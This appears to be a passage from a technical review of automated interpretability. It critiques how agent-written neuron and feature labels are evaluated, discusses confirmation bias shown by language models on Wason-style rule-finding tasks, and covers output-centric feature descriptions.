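The first row roughly measures sensitivity with a high activation threshold. About 70% of the sentences written from the ordinary labels did not activate the feature strongly, though some may have activated it weakly. This is direct evidence that labels made from active inputs are often too broad, at least for producing strong activations.

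Narrowing a label tends to raise this measure even when the label becomes too narrow. If a feature responds to "can't" everywhere, the label "*can't* at the start of a sentence" would still score perfectly. The agent's rule for accepting labels has the same weakness, because every text written from that label would succeed. The correlation partly guards against this, since a label that left out much of the feature's range should give poor predictions on the new texts. The correlation rose slightly on average, so the agent probably didn't improve the first measure just by making labels too narrow.

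Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's headline result is weaker than it looks. They ranked each original label against up to four revisions and counted how often any revision came first:

| Model running the agent | Features | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

If all five labels were equally good and the ranking were random, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time. The revisions often resemble each other, which makes them less independent, so a fairer baseline may be between 50% and 80%. Even so, these win rates are little evidence that revision helped. A better test would compare the original label with only the final revision, on texts written for neither.

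### Goodfire's tests of agent-written descriptions

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire reported three tests of descriptions that agents had written for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The agents ran experiments on the neurons, and another model then had to use the descriptions.

In one test, a judge model read a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. It was 95% accurate at telling activating passages from random text. This is a strong result for neurons, which many researchers had considered too mixed to describe. But random text contains few hard negatives, so the figure doesn't show how often a neuron stays inactive on passages that fit its description.

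The judge's overall accuracy doesn't determine what share of the passages it picks would activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 300 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of these and 95% of the rest. It would pick 285 active passages and 485 others, so only 37% of its picks would activate the neuron. If the neuron were active in only 10 passages, the share would be about 2%. If nearly all the judge's errors were active passages that it missed, the share could be close to 100% at the same overall accuracy.

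Another test measured whether a description could stand in for the neuron. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. A judge used the description to simulate the neuron's activation at each token, and these simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be undone, the simulation would undo about 0.006. This test is harder than predicting whether the neuron is active, because the judge also has to get the strength of the activation right wherever it affects the model's predictions.

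The 73% applies only to parts of the text where the neuron is highly active. Tigges and colleagues justify this limit with their finding that neurons have most of their influence at their extremes, so a description that works there should cover much of what the neuron contributes. But the limit also excludes the passages where a broad description would do the most harm. A judge told that a neuron responds to volcanoes might simulate it well in reports of eruptions, then wrongly predict a high activation in a text about a dormant volcano. The simulation would add the neuron's vector where the real neuron adds almost nothing, and a test restricted to high activations would miss this error.

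The agents' descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that fitted the top examples only by coincidence would be unlikely to allow this, so the descriptions probably capture something that drives the neurons. Writing new text also tests the descriptions outside the original dataset, which reading more of its top examples can't do.

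But one successful text is enough to beat the record. Someone given the label "volcanoes" could write 100 texts and set a new record even if only the five about eruptions activated the unit. The share of written texts that activate the unit, which Han and colleagues report, is a better measure of whether a label is too broad. A record-breaking text may also contain far more cues than normal writing does.

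All three tests check whether a description predicts what the neuron does. For anyone who wants to predict the model's behaviour, testingthewaters suggests also checking whether the explanation is more informative than reading the prompt. A perfectly accurate neuron description could fail this check if anyone who read the prompt could already guess what the model would write.

### Whether language models prefer confirming tests

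An agent that chooses its own experiments could make the same mistake as the students in Wason's 2-4-6 task, who mostly tested examples that fit their own guesses about the rule. Two 2026 studies gave language models versions of that task.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models three numbers that followed a hidden rule. The models alternated between guessing the rule and testing three new numbers, for up to 45 turns. The researchers ran 80 games with each of 11 model settings. Some settings used the same model with and without written reasoning before each answer.

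In every setting, the models favored tests that fitted their current guess, running between 1.4 and 7 of them for each test that contradicted it. Models that ran more contradicting tests usually found the rule more often, but other factors also mattered. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, although its share of contradicting tests fell sharply.

The researchers then tried two prompts based on ways of helping people with the task. One told the model to pick a property of its last example and then test an example with the opposite property. The other asked it to find two rules, called DAX and MED, as in the earlier experiment with people.

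| Model settings | No special prompt | "Opposites" prompt | Two-rule prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's summary gives the improvement as 42% to 56%, which matches the six settings with reasoning. Without reasoning, one prompt helped a little and the other made results slightly worse. An instruction to look for counterexamples therefore seems to help mainly when the model can reason about what a counterexample would be.

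Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned models on tests that a model had chosen under the "opposites" prompt. Without the prompt, the trained models found more rules than before, and the improvement carried over to a different game, in which they had to work out which objects switch on a machine. The smaller of two trained models also got better at correcting failed answers to competition mathematics problems. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of one set, up from 33% before training. The larger model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

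*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used categories of things instead of numbers, partly because models have probably read about Wason's task. A model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier (a small primate), all vertebrates, when the hidden category was "animal". It had up to 20 turns to find the category. Across 12 models, those with a larger share of positive tests solved fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of the games, and only 27% of its tests were positive. For models without extended reasoning, between 66% and 82% of tests were positive, and the best of these models solved 41% of the games. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in either study, so the preference for positive tests may be weaker now.

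Both studies mostly used games in which the first guess is too narrow, so positive tests rarely expose the mistake. Positive tests are better at exposing a label that is too broad, as the tests on "won't" and "don't" did for the label "n't". An agent's preference for positive tests therefore helps it catch overly broad labels, the error that top examples are most likely to hide, provided that it notices when a test fails.

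The preference for testing texts that fit the label does harm when the label leaves out a minority response. An agent that labelled Goodfire's "Colorado" neuron could write any number of texts about Colorado, and activate it every time, without discovering that the neuron also responds to tornadoes. Telling the agent to test texts that don't fit the label might not help much, because almost none of them would mention tornadoes. A fair sample of the neuron's strong activations would be more likely to reveal the tornado response. A good labelling loop therefore needs to test texts that fit the label and also check the label against new activating texts that the agent didn't write.

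### Describing what a unit does

Another approach to labeling a unit starts from the fixed vector that the unit adds to the model. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to turn this vector into a label.

The cheaper way compares the unit's vector v with the model's vocabulary. A language model ends with a matrix W that converts its internal vector into a score for each possible next token. Applying the same step to v gives

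token scores = W × normalise(v)

The unit makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring tokens less likely. An explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label. Computing the scores takes a single matrix multiplication and no dataset.

The second method measures the effect by experiment. The researchers run the model on 32 random prompts, then run it again with the unit's activation fixed at a high value. They average the change in each token's score and give the explainer the 20 tokens that rise most and the 20 that fall most. Unlike the first method, this includes the effects of later layers on the unit's contribution.

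The researchers compared these labels with ordinary ones on SAE features and neurons from four language models. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model wrote text. A judge then had to match the label to that text rather than to texts written while other units were amplified. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

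Labels based on top examples usually scored higher on the input test, and output-based labels usually scored higher on the output test, often by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally worked best. For Gemma 2, the combinations improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. Output-based methods sometimes came close to top examples even on the input test. On one set of Gemma features, they scored only 3.5 points lower when used together.

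A broad label can pass the input test even if most sentences that fit it don't activate the unit. If a label's sensitivity is 25%, at least one of five sentences that fit the label will activate the unit 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), and one is enough to pass if none of the other five sentences activates it. The test therefore shows that output-based labels are often related to the inputs that activate a unit, but not that they describe those inputs accurately.

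Output-based labels can also help researchers find inputs that activate a feature when the dataset contains none. Some SAE features look dead because nothing in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens and labels from their two methods to write new prompts for 1,850 such features. The prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker followed by one token. They show that the features can activate, but give little evidence about what the features respond to in ordinary writing.

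### Why an effect need not reveal its cause

A unit's effect on the output is not always enough to predict which inputs activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that responds mainly to sentences about competition in business and finance, while its vector promotes the idea of war. Someone told only that the feature promotes "war" would look for it in text about military history. The business sentences alone would not lead a reader to expect the feature to make the model write about war. Together, the inputs and the effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

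To see how common such differences are, the researchers compared both kinds of label for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each describes a different part of a larger meaning | 23% |
| The output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

An output label would be a reasonable guide to the inputs for the first group, but could mislead for most of the others. Even a more general label may make excessive breadth worse. Some units, such as those that track a token's position in the text, also have effects that are hard to put into words.

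Looking only at a neuron's effect on output can also hide which inputs activate it. In Shone and Dunlap's study, the automated description of the "John" neuron omits the name the neuron promotes, and nobody could infer the neuron's two unrelated kinds of input from that name.

Measuring effects can help choose which inputs to read, though. Arora and colleagues compare pairs of sentences such as "The parents…" and "The parent…", where the next word should be "are" or "is". They estimate a neuron's effect on that choice as

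effect ≈ change in activation × change in the output score per unit of activation

An explainer shown the inputs with the largest effects on the output might see important responses that a list of top-activating examples leaves out, because a moderate activation can have a large effect if the output is very sensitive to it. Inputs on which the unit does not activate could still be missing.

The gap between what activates a neuron and how the neuron affects the output matters more for some uses than for others. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected for safety work were usually worse detectors than trained classifiers, but they changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods. Someone steering a model sets the activation by hand, so they mainly need to know its effect on the output. A neuron used as a detector has to activate by itself on the right texts, so knowing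 that effect can't replace testing the neuron on texts that should activate it.
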